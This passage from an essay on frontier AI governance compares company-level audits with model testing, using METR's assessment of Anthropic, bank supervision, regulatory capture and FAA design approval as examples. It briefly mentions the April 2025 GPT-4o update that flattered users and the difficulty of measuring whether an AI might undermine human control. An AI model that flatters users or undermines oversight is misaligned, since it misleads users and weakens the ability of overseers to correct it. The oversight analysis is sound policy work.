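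The deeper access came with limits on what METR could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so that it would not help other developers. METR could freely share its overall conclusions and publish a table describing the important evidence it could not discuss. That is more candid than leaving the evidence out without saying so, but outsiders still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

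Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such trust is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. AI auditors often have to invent the rules during the audit, whereas financial auditors apply accounting rules that others have argued over for decades. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't help to improve the rules for AI audits.

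### Good procedures and bad models

A company can follow sound procedures and still build a dangerous model. OpenAI tested the April 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered users before releasing it, and an auditor who had checked only whether OpenAI ran its tests would have found nothing wrong. This risk grows if auditors come to check only that documents exist, which Brundage and colleagues warn could reduce auditing to a "checkbox exercise".

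The best reply is that a review of the company should include its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect many decisions under an entity-based regime to involve models. An auditor could choose a claim in the safety case at random and rerun the experiment behind it on the model's actual weights. This would show whether the company's result holds up, though it wouldn't reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for.

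Deciding when to stop a release is harder with a company-level review than with a product test, where a failure gives officials something specific to refuse. An audit might find that monitoring is patchy, security is improving and two safety teams are short of staff, and it isn't obvious whether that should delay next week's launch. Bank supervisors, who also review whole companies, saw many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't force it to fix them in time. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

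Companies' own policies don't reliably provide a stopping point either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that the current version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which tests will matter next year, but an auditor who checks a company against its own policy can't enforce commitments the company has removed from it.

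A regulator could create stopping points by setting conditions that a company must meet before it makes certain decisions. For example, a company might have to resolve every serious finding about its monitoring before it gives a stronger model to its staff. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which developers would register each frontier model with the government and confidentially disclose its size, training data, test results and known risks. They wouldn't have to meet any standard to register. But commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.

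### Continuous supervision and capture

Periodic audits can miss whatever happens between them. Bank regulators address this with continuous supervision. The same officials follow a firm all year and have legal powers to demand documents, question staff and attend internal meetings. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Nuclear regulators go further and keep resident inspectors at power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at between five and ten, so supervising them at the Federal Reserve's staffing levels would take roughly 75 to 200 people. A government could afford that, but it may struggle to find enough people who understand frontier models and don't already work for the companies.

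Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor over an unwelcome report. METR itself has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

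Legal authority would address the complaint about power but not the one about closeness to the developer. Supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to share its view of what is reasonable, or hope to work there later. Regulators call this capture, and it is especially hard to detect when supervisors use a lot of discretion and keep what they learn confidential. Peter Wills, who has argued for supervising frontier developers in this way, lists remedies from banking and nuclear power, including moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a firm they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once.

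Comparing companies suits AI particularly well. If one supervisor has come to accept patchy monitoring as normal, a comparison across four companies will tend to reveal it. METR's pilot in early 2026 took roughly this form. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an independent body to audit the auditors. These measures don't remove the problem, but a reviewer who tests only the final model is easy to fool in other ways, because the company controls nearly everything the reviewer sees.

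### Approving the company and the product

Other industries often review both the manufacturer and the product. Hadfield notes that the US Food and Drug Administration registers the establishments that make medical devices as well as the devices they sell. The Federal Aviation Administration issues a production certificate, separate from the type certificate, to a manufacturer that shows it can reliably build aircraft to the approved design.

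The two approvals let the FAA respond separately to failures in design and in production. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts, shown in the drawings, that hold the panel in place. The FAA let the MAX 9 fly again after inspections, but it capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. With only a type certificate to act on, the agency would have had to choose between grounding a sound design and leaving the factory alone.

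Model weights can be copied exactly, so an AI company has little need for an ordinary production certificate. European and British aviation rules offer a closer parallel. They require a company that designs large aircraft to be approved as a design organisation, by showing that it has competent staff, independent internal checks and a system for controlling its designs. An approved company may classify its own design changes and approve the minor ones, but the authority still certifies each new type.

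For frontier AI, approval of the developer could determine how much freedom it has between model reviews. A developer with good monitoring and accurate records might make routine updates under an agreed change plan. If auditors found that it had misclassified several changes, it would have to submit each update for review until it had fixed the problem. Officials could then respond to a bad audit without ordering a shutdown, and they could still refuse a release when they reviewed the model.

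Delegation of this kind failed at Boeing, where the FAA had let company employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. An AI regulator would therefore need to recheck a random sample of the changes the company called minor. It would also need a rule for models from developers too small or too new to hold a company approval, and for published weights, where a developer's strong record of supervising models after release matters very little.
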